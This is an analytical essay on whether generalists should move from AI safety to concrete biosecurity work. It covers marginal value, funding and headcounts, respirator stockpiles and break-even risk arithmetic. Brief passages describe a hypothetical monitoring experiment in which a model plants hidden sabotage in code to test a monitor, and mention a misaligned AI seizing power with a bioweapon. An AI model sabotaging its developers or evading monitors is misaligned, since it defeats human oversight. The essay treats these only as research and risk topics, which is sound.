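# Concrete biosecurity interventions and the case for prioritizing AI safety

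## The question, and what “concrete” means

Biosecurity and AI safety draw on some of the same workers and donors. Some people who think AI is the larger existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) still argue that the next worker or dollar should often go to biosecurity, because it has well-specified projects that need someone to run them. Others reply that well-specified projects reflect a field's maturity rather than its importance, or that AI safety now has such projects too.

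Biosecurity here means preventing engineered pandemics, or surviving them if prevention fails. AI safety means keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, either through misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or through misuse, where people use it to do great harm. The fields overlap when someone builds a pathogen with an AI model's help. Ajeya Cotra (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, counts that case as a biological risk but counts a misaligned AI using a bioweapon to seize power as an AI risk. She adds that biodefence would help in both cases, so her classification somewhat understates the value of biosecurity work.

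Four kinds of biosecurity work recur in the dispute. In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make synthetic DNA check each order for dangerous sequences and vet the customer who placed it. In metagenomic surveillance, laboratories sequence all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, to find pathogens that nobody had thought to test for. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light of about 200 to 235 nanometres, which inactivates airborne pathogens in occupied rooms. Stockpiles of protective equipment, chiefly elastomeric respirators (reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters), would let essential workers keep power and water running during a lethal pandemic.

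### Marginal value

The marginal value of work on a problem is the good that the next unit of money or labour would do, given the resources people already devote to it. This can differ greatly from the problem's importance. Mass immunisation of children does enormous good, but governments and large foundations already pay for most of it, so a new donor may do more good by giving elsewhere.

The usual way to estimate marginal value in this debate is to split it into importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014:

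good done / extra unit = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra unit)

The middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. The first bracket is importance, the good done by each share of the problem solved. The second is tractability, the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. The third is neglectedness, the percentage increase in resources that one extra person or dollar provides. One more person is a large percentage increase for a team of ten and a negligible one for a workforce of ten thousand.

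An additional worker can do more good on the less important of two problems, as an invented example shows. Solving 1% of problem A does 10 units of good, and solving 1% of problem B does 1. Two thousand people work on A and a hundred on B. The two are equally tractable, so a 1% larger workforce solves another 0.1% of either.

| | Good per 1% solved | % solved per 1% more staff | % more staff per extra person | Good per extra person |
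|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Problem B | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

A matters ten times as much as B, but B is twenty times as neglected, so an additional person does twice as much good working on B. If B were also more tractable, its advantage would grow in proportion.

However, B's lead disappears as people move from A to B, assuming that tractability stays fixed. This is the assumption of logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources yields about the same additional progress. After about 90 moves, the two problems offer the same marginal value, with some 1,910 of the 2,100 workers still on A. So in this example, the next person should initially work on B, even though the best allocation keeps about ten of every eleven workers on A.

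One funder's grants give a rough indication of how neglected the two fields are. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and $65 million to biosecurity. An extra dollar would therefore have increased the biosecurity portfolio by a percentage about 5.4 times as large as it would have increased the AI portfolio.

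That is a single funder, and the answer depends heavily on where the boundary of the problem is drawn. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, an older profile of the field by Gregory Lewis, put biosecurity spending in the billions of dollars a year, or about $1 billion after a guessed adjustment for quality. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* cites an estimate by Chris Bakerlee, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that around 160 people work full-time on existential risk from biology. Both figures could be right, since the second describes a small field inside a large one. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that it usually counts only the people who aim directly at the problem. It accounts for everyone else's work by lowering its estimate of tractability, since others will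 already have tried many of the promising approaches. Either boundary is workable if it stays the same across all three factors. Someone who takes 160 people as the size of the field has to ask what the next 160 would achieve, given everything governments and public health agencies have already done.

Comparing a narrow problem with a broad one can also mislead. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. Comparing “respirators for power-station workers” with “AI safety” has the same flaw, because it sets a hand-picked project against the average of a whole field. A fair comparison would put the best available biosecurity project beside the best available AI safety project, or one whole field beside the other.

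### Four properties of concreteness

People in this debate use “concrete” as praise, and funders now ask for concrete results. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for biosecurity work in 2026 especially encouraged applicants who would judge themselves by whether they achieved “a concrete real-world outcome”. The word covers at least four properties, and a project can have some of them without the others.

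A project can be called "concrete" in four senses. It may have a specified task, so that a competent newcomer could learn what to do on the first day. It may have a measurable output that an outsider could check. It may have a known link from that output to lower risk, meaning there is good reason to believe that more of the output makes catastrophe less likely, and a rough idea of by how much. Finally, experts may agree that the work helps.

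The respirator stockpile is a good test case because it is about as well specified as work on existential risk gets. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, proposed it in *The four pillars* (2025) as part of a biodefence plan that combines protective equipment, protected buildings, detection and rapid medical countermeasures. He gives each of the first three parts a “victory condition”, a checkable result that marks the project as done. For masks, the condition is that most of the world's critical workers can get an elastomeric respirator within 24 hours, with a rated fit factor above 100 (the mask lets in less than one particle in a hundred). He thinks a concerted effort could achieve this for the United States by the end of 2027, with 30 million respirators and less than $500 million.

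An auditor could easily count the masks, but their link to lower risk is harder to establish. Snyder-Beattie starts from physics. A pathogen has to enter a body to do harm, the lungs are the hardest route to protect, and filters stop particles of any kind. His case also requires workers to wear the masks properly, which he expects them to do if infection means near-certain death, and to have clean places to take the masks off, eat and sleep. Enough people must be protected to keep infrastructure going, and the studies he draws on range from 12 million to 45 million for the United States alone. He is also less confident that a factor of 100 would suffice against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because people might inhale them from soil and dust as well as from one another. Nobody has seen a stockpile keep a society going through a pandemic this severe.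 *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* similarly states that existing equipment may already be enough to protect a household, but that scaling up that protection during a crisis remains a hard problem.

An AI safety project can have the same profile. Suppose a team builds a monitor, a second AI model that checks a more capable model's code and flags sabotage. The team instructs the capable model to hide flaws in some of its programs, and records how many the monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. The task is as clear as buying masks, and the output is a percentage that another laboratory could reproduce. But even if the monitor catches 95% of the planted flaws, how much it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on whether a future model that sabotages its developers of its own accord would do so in the ways the team tested, and on whether developers would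 run the monitor and act on its warnings.

Both projects have the first two properties, but neither has an established link to lower risk. Engineers understand how the masks work, so the uncertainty there is about logistics and how people behave under extreme fear. For the monitor, the uncertainty extends to the threat itself, a system that does not yet exist and might adapt to the monitor. The mask project therefore looks more concrete, though counting masks or planted flaws is not a way to measure the difference.

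Nobody can measure a fall in the probability of catastrophe, so work in both fields has to rely on proxies, quantities that people can measure now and use in its place. Some proxies are much further from observable fact than others, even within the same plan. Snyder-Beattie's victory condition for detection is that people recognise any novel pathogen at least a month before most of the world would have caught it. If infections double every three days, a month is ten doublings, a factor of about a thousand, so the system has to raise the alarm by the time roughly 0.1% of people have had the disease. This target is precise, but it refers to pathogens that do not exist, so a surveillance team can test itself only against known viruses and simulations.

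Experts can agree that something helps without agreeing on how much, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the prevention work his team funds, including DNA synthesis screening, consists of common-sense things that “basically everyone agrees would be good”. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II*, he writes that the priority of screening guidelines depends on how much of the risk comes from each source. If most of it came from states that can make their own DNA, for example, screening commercial orders would remove little of it.

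In the three-factor formula, concreteness matters only as evidence about tractability, and that evidence can mislead in either direction. On 80,000 Hours' scoring, a 10% chance of solving an entire problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction in it, so a project does not score higher just for being well specified. It has to solve more of the problem in expectation. But *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* allows an exception for problems nobody has a plan for solving, such as teleportation, where an additional researcher would hardly know where to begin. Much of the disagreement about AI safety is over whether it is better described as a field whose projects have widely varying but possibly large payoffs, or as one where nobody yet knows how to make progress on a good share of the work.

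### Two claims that people run together

Proponents claim only that some people should move to biosecurity at the margin. Cotra, writing as a colleague of Snyder-Beattie's, directed her advice at “a number of” generalists and called AI risk “a lot more important overall” in the same post. Hazell, in *JulianHazell's quick takes*, endorsed her advice for generalists, especially those good at getting things done. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* says that the next three to five entrepreneurial people undecided between the fields should choose biology. None of this implies that AI safety has too many people in total, just as the ninety moves in the invented example didn't imply that A should close down.

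The claim that AI safety should not be a priority at all needs a different argument, one showing that the risk from AI is small, that work on it achieves almost nothing, or that the work does as much harm as good. Even the best possible respirator programme would not establish any of these. An equally easy mistake in the opposite direction is to reply to Cotra that AI is the bigger risk, which she had already granted.

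A marginal claim also has to specify the unit, such as one more person or one more dollar. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* describes biosecurity as having money available but lacking people who can run a large project on their own. If so, another such person is worth a good deal and another dollar perhaps much less. 80,000 Hours also estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median one, a difference far larger than the twofold advantage in the table. Someone with a rare gift for machine learning research could therefore accept the marginal claim and still have good reason to stay in AI safety.

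The margin also changes as funding grows. When Cotra wrote in October 2025, Coefficient Giving was increasing its yearly biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and it committed more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Its AI safety commitments grew about as fast, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected for the whole of 2026. It gave about five and a half times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. At least for this funder, then, biosecurity was still as neglected relative to AI safety as it had been in 2024, and Cotra's advice rested partly on that neglect.

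## The case for putting concrete biosecurity work first at the margin

In advice posted on 2 October 2025, Ajeya Cotra put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but she still bet that a number of generalists (people good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done) should leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. She thought biosecurity was far more neglected and had plenty of "pretty straightforward object-level work" that could remove a large share of the risk. Such work seemed to her much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research.

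Cotra also expected the move to appeal to people who find the theories of change in AI murky, meaning that they can't see clearly how the work would lower the risk. Someone who writes an AI policy briefing may never learn whether an official read it, let alone whether it made anyone safer, while an engineer testing a new respirator can measure how much air leaks past the seal and try again the next day. She thought the move would particularly suit engineers and physical scientists, as well as people who want technical problems with quick feedback but wouldn't be good machine learning researchers.

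Hazell's later endorsement, which quotes Cotra's post, is more cautious. He admitted that, like her, he hadn't thought about the matter a great deal. He was "quite confident" that generalists looking for their next job should at least strongly consider biosecurity, which leaves open whether they should work in it.

Snyder-Beattie gave his own reasons in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. When he worked at an Oxford institute that studied existential risk, nearly everyone around him focused on AI. Biosecurity already had a large community, but few of its members thought about the worst cases, and he estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover them. He considers the problem very tractable and at most about ten times less important than AI. Even with a 30% chance of extinction from AI and a 1–3% chance from biology, he said, biosecurity's tractability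 and neglect could outweigh the difference.

He thinks the problem is tractable because attackers, who can spend far less than defenders, still have to reach people, and physical barriers can block pathogens. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States paid well over $1 billion for more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine, whereas a postdoctoral researcher made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. Snyder-Beattie puts that ratio at 10,000 to 1. He imagines one person in a box, into which an attacker and a defender can each release whatever they like, and thinks the person would probably die. He then imagines ten people in ten connected boxes, where the attacker infects the first person and the defender can build walls. Microbes can't get through a wall, so the defender has a good chance of saving the others. Walls and filters also work against pathogens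 that nobody has predicted.

### The plan and the list of projects

The four pillars plan follows from this argument. Its first three pillars, respirators, protected buildings and early detection, would keep people alive and infrastructure running while scientists developed treatments for whatever pathogen had appeared. For deliberate attacks, Snyder-Beattie preferred this to listing every type of threatening pathogen and preparing a drug or vaccine for each, because a determined adversary could make something that was not on the list. He thought the first three pillars might give widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Introducing his interview with Snyder-Beattie for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said the team believed the plan could cut the risk by at least half.

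The victory condition for protected buildings is a guidebook or AI assistant good enough for a randomly selected group of people to retrofit a building within two weeks, using existing or stockpiled materials. The retrofit would have to cut pathogens from outside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The pillars also depend on one another, so a failure in one could undo much of the good done by the others. Workers in respirators need clean buildings to return to, the people inside need someone to go out and keep the power on, and neither group will take precautions until someone notices the pandemic.

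The mask budget also covers only the United States, so worldwide protection would cost more. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity estimate that covering essential workers everywhere would cost around $50 billion over 20 years.

In 2026 Bakerlee, who works on Snyder-Beattie's team, listed ten projects that needed someone to run them and gave each a tentative victory condition.

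| Project | Victory condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Respirator stockpiles | Six months' protection for all critical workers in at least three countries, with 500 million people between them | End of 2027 |
| Testing safeguards | A permanent team that regularly tries to get past the safeguards of DNA suppliers, AI companies and other biotech suppliers | Mid-2027 |
| Demonstrations for policymakers | Briefings on AI-assisted biology for all relevant US congressional offices and agencies, and for at least five other jurisdictions | Mid-2027 |
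| Mirror-life policy | Binding restrictions in every jurisdiction capable of developing mirror life | End of 2028 |
| Home-made cleanrooms | A tested guide with which untrained households cut airborne particles a thousandfold for a week | End of 2027 |
| Home-made respirators | A thousandfold cut for four hours, using items found in over 80% of US homes | End of 2027 |
| Particle sensors | A wearable sensor that can confirm a thousandfold cut, and costs under $1 or is ready for rapid mass production | End of 2027 |
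| Food stockpiles | Reserves at least 25% larger in three major industrial economies | End of 2027 |
| Public awareness | Three full-time journalists, ten regular newsletters, and average graduates who rank the threat among the ten most pressing | End of 2027 |
| Recruitment | A capable owner for every other project | End of 2026 |

Only the cleanrooms, home-made respirators and sensors are mainly engineering problems. People who take on mirror-life policy or the briefings will spend their time on communications and politics, and Cotra expected some people to switch in order to avoid that work. A project can also have a checkable goal without anyone knowing how to reach it. In rough tests with tape and towels, Bakerlee's colleagues cut particles of the hardest-to-filter sizes by about thirtyfold, but the cleanroom target is a thousandfold for a broader range of sizes. The journalists are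 easy to count, but it is hard to say how much safer a third one would make the world. Bakerlee himself calls the projects strong hypotheses and wants their owners to check that each is the right thing to work on.

The largest reduction in biological risk that Snyder-Beattie credits to anyone came from much less concrete work. He used to put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1–2%, and thinks it has since fallen by a factor of two to four because scientists now almost unanimously oppose making them. That would be a fall of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, about as much as the four pillars plan might achieve. It came about because scientists investigated the danger, 38 of them published a warning in December 2024, and most of those who had hoped to build the organism changed their minds. If his estimate is right, a small number of people in biosecurity can achieve a great deal,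 but this example doesn't show that well-specified tasks are the reason.

### The break-even arithmetic

The midpoints of Cotra's ranges are 2% for biological risk and 25% for AI risk. Halving the biological risk would remove one percentage point, as would cutting the AI risk by a twenty-fifth, from 25% to 24%. Coefficient Giving expected to commit $1 billion or more to AI safety in 2026. If that money cut AI risk by one point, it would match a biodefence programme that halved the biological risk for the same amount. Nobody knows whether it will. The comparison is also between whole programmes, while Cotra's advice is about the next person.

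The three-factor formula can compare the value of adding one person to each field. AI risk is 12.5 times as large, but suppose that AI safety also has ten times as many workers, which makes biosecurity ten times as neglected. The remaining difference is a factor of 1.25. For the next person to do as much good in biosecurity as in AI safety, a 1% larger workforce would have to solve 1.25 times as large a share of the problem in biosecurity.

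The difference appears smaller in actual headcounts. Bakerlee's figure for biosecurity is 160 people, while one count for AI safety in 2025 found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. At that ratio of 6.9 to 1, biosecurity has to be 1.8 times as tractable as AI safety to break even.

These counts use different definitions. Bakerlee counts people by the purpose of their job, while the AI figure is the sum of estimated staff at organisations that work on AI safety, so it leaves out academics and company researchers who do such work under another name. It also includes institutions with much wider interests. For example, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on the governance of transformative AI. Using Snyder-Beattie's figure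 of fewer than 100 people in biosecurity would raise the ratio above 11 and lower the break-even point to about 1.1.

The risk estimates matter more than the headcounts. The table assumes that 160 people work on biosecurity and shows how many times as tractable as AI safety it has to be to come first at the margin.

| Risk from biology and from AI | 600 AI workers (technical only) | 1,100 AI workers | 1,600 AI workers (tenfold) |
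|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 20% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2% and 25% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 1% and 30% | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

Snyder-Beattie's claim that biology is within an order of magnitude of AI holds if the risks are 3% and 30%. If they are 1% and 30%, the gap is thirtyfold, and his argument requires biosecurity to be considerably more tractable. The philosopher Toby Ord's older estimates, in his book *The Precipice*, are much more favorable to the argument. He gave unaligned AI a one in ten chance of causing extinction or a comparable disaster within a century, and engineered pandemics one in thirty. With that threefold gap, biosecurity would come out ahead on the 1,100 count even if it were half as tractable as AI safety.

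At the middle estimates, the argument requires biosecurity to be about twice as tractable as AI safety, which is a modest requirement if Cotra has described the available work accurately. But the argument supports moving only a limited number of people. If returns are logarithmic and biosecurity is exactly twice as tractable, moving about 14 people from the 1,100 in AI safety to the 160 in biosecurity would equalise the marginal value of the two fields. If biosecurity is three times as tractable, the number is about 84. These calculations treat workers as interchangeable, which they aren't, but the results are consistent with the modest shift that proponents recommend.

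Eli Lifland, a forecaster, replied to Cotra that comparing existential risks leaves out other ways AI could shape the future, such as an AI-assisted coup. Cotra answered that anyone motivated by these concerns and suited to working on them has a much stronger reason to stay in AI than most people do. She said that most generalists in the field work on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, and that the comparison with biology is fair for that work. If the additional stakes doubled the importance of someone's AI work, the break-even figure would rise from 1.8 to 3.6.

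Biodefence can also protect against AI, which shifts the comparison in the other direction. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that good defences could make biological weapons less attractive to a hostile AI system. If they lowered AI risk by a hundredth, from 25% to 24.75%, that would add a quarter of a percentage point to the one point gained by halving the biological risk.

### Where the estimates come from

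Cotra and Snyder-Beattie give the same range for biological risk, but Cotra said she took hers largely from him and that biology was "definitely not my lane". Their matching ranges therefore count as one estimate. Hazell was endorsing Cotra, and Bakerlee credits Snyder-Beattie with many of the ideas behind his list, so neither adds much independent support.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the estimate. The philosopher David Thorstad replied to Cotra that there was little evidence of existential risk from biology, and that people rarely told him what they were worried about. When they did, he found it implausible. Snyder-Beattie answered with mirror life, which he would consider an existential risk if humanity were unprepared. Mirror life is a specific threat with a published scientific case, but he thinks its probability may now be down to 0.25%, which is at most a quarter of his 1–3%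 total. The rest has to come from other engineered pathogens, which specialists are reluctant to describe in public because the details could help an attacker. Their caution is reasonable, but it means donors and job-seekers have to take much of the estimate on trust.

Independent forecasts are mostly lower. 80,000 Hours considers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected estimates from subject experts and experienced forecasters, perhaps the best source available. The groups' median estimates of the chance that biology causes human extinction ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. The highest estimate matches the low end of Snyder-Beattie's range, although his figure may include catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Anyone who uses the tournament's biological estimates should also use its AI estimates, rather than Cotra's 25%, because forecasters who are sceptical about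 one extreme risk may be sceptical about the other.

The claim that the plan would halve the risk is its designers' judgement, which Wiblin reported without a calculation. The claim also covers all four pillars, while the budget of less than $1 billion covers only three. On the fourth, medical countermeasures, Snyder-Beattie has offered only a hunch that they should in theory work against any future biological weapon. If the whole plan removed a quarter of the risk instead of half, a 2% cut in AI risk would match it.

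He told 80,000 Hours that prevention was "Plan A" and took up most of his team's budget at the time, though he thought the newer strategies in the plan might absorb a lot more funding. Their smaller share doesn't count against giving them the next dollar, since a new project can be valuable precisely because nobody has funded it yet. But the grants show that the team did not consider concreteness enough reason to put defence ahead of prevention.

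Several of these people were also recruiting. Snyder-Beattie used the interview to advertise for grantmakers, researchers and someone to lead a respirator nonprofit. Cotra suggested applying to work with him, and Bakerlee made headhunting a project in its own right. There is little reason to doubt recruiters about which jobs are vacant, but their views are weaker evidence of how much risk the work removes. The shortage of capable people also isn't unique to biosecurity, since leaders in the existential risk field who met in early 2026 broadly agreed that AI safety, too, was short of talent more than money.

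The best outside test of whether biosecurity offers clear choices comes from Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for new charities and helps people found them. In 2022 its staff sifted nearly 200 ideas in health security, a category that included natural pandemics and drug-resistant infections (Ambitious Impact and weeatquince, 2023, in *CE*). They found the area "high-uncertainty and data-poor", much more so than global health and somewhat more so than animal welfare. Their two final recommendations were to advocate for a new way of paying for antimicrobial drugs and to press for academic guidelines limiting research that could help someone cause a pandemic.

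In a comment on the second recommendation, Ben Stewart pointed out that the cost-effectiveness model used a figure of 1.6 million expected deaths a year from such research. The figure seemed to him to assume one pandemic in 50 years that kills 80 million people. The model's result depended heavily on that assumption, and no past record could have settled whether it was right.

This finding weakens any claim that biosecurity's value is well measured, but it doesn't show that AI safety's value is measured any better. Charity Entrepreneurship did not compare the two. Ambitious Impact and weeatquince explain that the staff chose health security partly because smaller disasters had left a historical record, and that the staff tended to distrust risk estimates based on speculation about future technology. The staff also thought they had ranked the ideas fairly well despite the lack of data. Cotra's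 argument depends only on biosecurity having a relative advantage, which it could have even if data are scarce.

80,000 Hours thinks biosecurity is more tractable than AI safety because it has a larger and better-established field, mature sciences of disease and medicine to draw on, and several concrete interventions that are very likely to reduce catastrophic risk. It still ranks AI as the somewhat more pressing problem. Unlike Cotra, it considers AI safety the more neglected of the two, because it compares AI safety with the whole of biosecurity. It puts biodefence spending in the United States alone at $27 billion in 2026. Proponents of switching can reasonably use the narrow count of 160 people instead, as long as they judge tractability using the same narrow definition of the field.

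None of these proponents claims that AI safety should not be a priority. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a 2026 recruiting post by someone who works with student groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, has the boldest wording. It repeats an estimate that protective equipment, biohardening, detection and medical countermeasures could remove almost 95% of the existential risk from biology, and says there is "such strong consensus" on how to reduce it. The post gives no derivation for the 95%, which is far above the halving that Wiblin reported. But it presents AI safety's student groups and mentoring as models for biosecurity, and does not suggest that AI safety should shrink. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* concedes that the case for existential risk is stronger for misaligned AI than for biology. The organisers of the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship go further and describe biodefence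 as a hedge for scenarios in which AI is a major source of the threat.

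## The case that concreteness reflects a field's maturity

Cotra's case depends partly on her belief that straightforward work is much harder to find in AI than in biosecurity. Someone can accept this and still deny that it counts against AI safety. People in a new field have to work out what the problem is before they can tell newcomers what to do, so a shortage of well-specified projects may mean only that the field is young.

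Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but its parts are in print. Carrick Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for work at a field's early stage in his 2017 post *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. The EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* defines it as sorting out ideas and questions in a "pre-paradigmatic" area, where the core concepts, questions and methods are still vague. Flynn claimed that tangled and poorly defined questions were holding up the whole field of AI strategy. Even a little progress on them could have "massive multiplicative effects", he thought, by opening up large areas of work for other researchers and for people putting plans into practice. He has since marked the post as no longer endorsed, so it is better evidence of how the field looked in 2017 than of what he believes now.

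If specific projects come out of disentangling a problem, their absence is weak evidence about how much the problem matters. Given two equally dangerous problems, a newcomer will usually find more to do on the one people have studied longer.

On this argument, the early work also deserves part of the credit for what follows. In a made-up example, five people spend four years working out which defences are worth building, and a hundred people then build them. Without the five, the hundred would have had nothing useful to do for another three years. The planners put in 20 person-years and gained 300 person-years of useful work, or 15 for each one they spent. But if someone else would have produced the same plan three months later, the planners gained only 25, or 1.25 for each one they spent, so their work was worth little more than anyone else's.

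### How biosecurity got its projects

Biosecurity work on existential risk went from loose ideas to targets with dates in less than ten years, which makes it a useful test of whether concreteness reflects a field's maturity. Connell (2017), in *The Challenge of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, reported that several groups were still trying to create a framework for thinking about biological events that could cause sudden, worldwide disaster.

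In his profile for 80,000 Hours, which replaced one from 2016, Gregory Lewis wrote that the shape of the risks, the best ways to have an impact and how people could contribute all remained unclear. He knew of four main centres that worked explicitly on the problem. Jobs there were rare, although he expected the field to absorb dozens of people "at maturity", and a list of projects for outside researchers was still in development. He nevertheless thought these risks were plausibly among the most important challenges facing humankind. He was therefore already judging the importance of the problem separately from the state of the field, as one should if the maturity argument is right.

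In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on existential risk, described what success might look like but didn't set out projects to achieve it. Cheap genetic sequencing would reveal any new pathogen, while physical barriers, sterilisation and robots would stop it from spreading. Countries could put these defences in place beforehand because they don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Shulman guessed that some rich countries, given years of warning, could bring their buildings up to standards inspired by the most secure laboratories, but only through an effort on the scale of the Second World War. He didn't expect them to spend that much on a speculative risk.

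In January 2022, Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley published a list of projects, *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*. They thought most of the projects could each cut catastrophic biological risk by more than about 1% of its current level (from 1% to 0.99% or lower, for example). They proposed a detection centre that would sequence samples from volunteer travellers, perhaps only 100 a day, for under $50 million a year. They also proposed refuges where teams would take turns living in quarantine, which Snyder-Beattie estimated would cost very roughly $100–300 million each. But they hadn't investigated the details thoroughly, and wrote that their confidence in specific pathways "varies widely".

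The victory conditions of 2025 and 2026 are much firmer, partly because the projects changed. In 2022 Snyder-Beattie and Alley hoped that engineers would design a new protective suit cheap enough for the US government to buy 100 million. Snyder-Beattie's later plan relies on elastomeric respirators, which manufacturers already make, and on buildings that ordinary people could retrofit. An engineer who had spent the three years in between on the suit might have learned a lot, but would not have been working on what the plan now prioritizes.

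The early thinking seems to have contributed to the later projects. A small group spent years working out what to do, and some of them then wrote the job descriptions. Lewis thanked Shulman, Snyder-Beattie and Bakerlee for discussions. Snyder-Beattie and Alley thanked Bakerlee, who went on to write the 2026 list, and referred readers to Shulman's essay for more on why physical barriers are hard to engineer around.

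But biosecurity had also gone without a list for reasons other than its youth. When Snyder-Beattie and Alley published theirs, one reader asked why it had taken so long, and whether a few people working full-time could have written one about as good several years earlier. Another replied that the field had first needed to separate existential threats from smaller ones, which fits the maturity argument. But a third noted that reports over the previous decade had highlighted many of the ideas. Others mentioned the fear of spreading dangerous information, which had made people reluctant to bring newcomers into the field. To the extent that secrecy or a lack of staff delayed the list, we can't infer much from its absence about how well anyone understood the problem.

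### Whether AI safety is younger or harder

One commenter on the 2022 list regretted that nobody had a similar list of large, clearly beneficial projects for reducing existential risk from AI. The commenter thought this was partly because the AI situation was more confusing and required "more and harder disentanglement work". The commenter also thought it would help if more people worked on strategic clarity, meaning a better idea of which large actions would be useful.

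AI safety should catch up with biosecurity given enough time and people if it just has more disentangling to do, but if the problem is harder to disentangle, the field may remain short of good projects for decades.

The dates lend some support to the second possibility. Connell and Flynn both wrote in 2017, when people in each field were still struggling to frame the problem. Eight years later, biosecurity had victory conditions, while Cotra still found straightforward work much scarcer in AI. *AI Safety is Challenging*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, still calls the field pre-paradigmatic because researchers disagree about the core problems and the main ways a catastrophe could happen. For example, some expect an AI system to take over, while others expect people to lose control gradually.

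But the two fields did not have equal opportunities to mature. Biosecurity could borrow from medicine and engineering, and a respirator filter works on the same principles now as it did in 2017. AI researchers were studying a technology that was itself changing. Ord noted in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026 that neither large language models nor transformers, the neural network design behind them, had existed nine years earlier. Some of the disentangling in 2017 concerned systems very unlike the ones companies later built. AI safety may therefore have matured less than biosecurity over eight years of work, but that would not show that the problem is permanently intractable, and certainly not that it is small.

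### The streetlight effect

A preference for concrete projects can also lead people to work on the wrong thing because it is easy to specify. This would be an example of the streetlight effect, named after a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the dark but looks for them under a lamp post because the light is better there.

People in biosecurity have made that kind of mistake. Lewis wrote that existing work often overlooked the largest risks and largely didn't focus on the ways such disasters were most likely to arise. According to Snyder-Beattie and Alley, existing early-warning systems looked almost exclusively for known pathogens. A test for smallpox is much easier to specify than a test for something nobody has seen, but the second may matter more in an attack with an engineered pathogen.

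Demand for measurable results can pull an organisation away from work on catastrophic risk that it has already begun. A commenter on the 2022 list worked for a company that spent part of its early years trying to detect outbreaks from emergency calls. Its customers mostly wanted to improve more visible measures of their own performance, and the company came to spend almost all its time on other services.

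Still, looking under the lamp can be sensible. Suppose the keys have a 10% chance of being under the lamp, where the drunk would find them nine times out of ten, and a 90% chance of being in the dark, where he would find them one time in twenty. Searching under the lamp gives him a 9% chance of success, and searching in the dark gives him 4.5%. He makes a mistake only if he ignores how likely the keys are to be under the lamp.

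Cotra's argument has the same structure, since she weighed clear projects against the size of each risk. She may have misjudged either, but she didn't choose biosecurity only because its projects were clear. The objection is stronger against someone who moves to biosecurity because a target with a date is satisfying to work towards, without asking how much risk would remain after meeting it.

### What maturity means for someone choosing now

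Someone looking for a job has to choose among fields as they are now. If AI safety has little work for an additional generalist this year, that person's marginal value there is low, even if the lack of work is entirely due to the field's youth. The maturity argument supports the importance of AI safety, which Cotra never disputed, but it does little to weaken her advice about the next worker.

Flynn's post illustrates this. He thought AI strategy had poorly defined questions and lacked the institutions to absorb new researchers and use them well. He saw strong demand for people who, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, were good at disentangling such questions and could work fairly independently. Someone with that rare talent might do far more good in an immature field than in a mature one. The same probably isn't true of a capable operations manager, at least until the researchers have projects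 that need managing, and Cotra was writing partly for people with such skills. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* similarly suggests that AI has a greater need for more specialized skills, such as machine learning and diplomacy.

A mature field is usually less neglected, because clear projects attract workers and money. For this reason, 80,000 Hours doesn't treat biosecurity's established institutions purely as an advantage. In the three-factor formula, lower neglectedness could cancel out the benefit of higher tractability.

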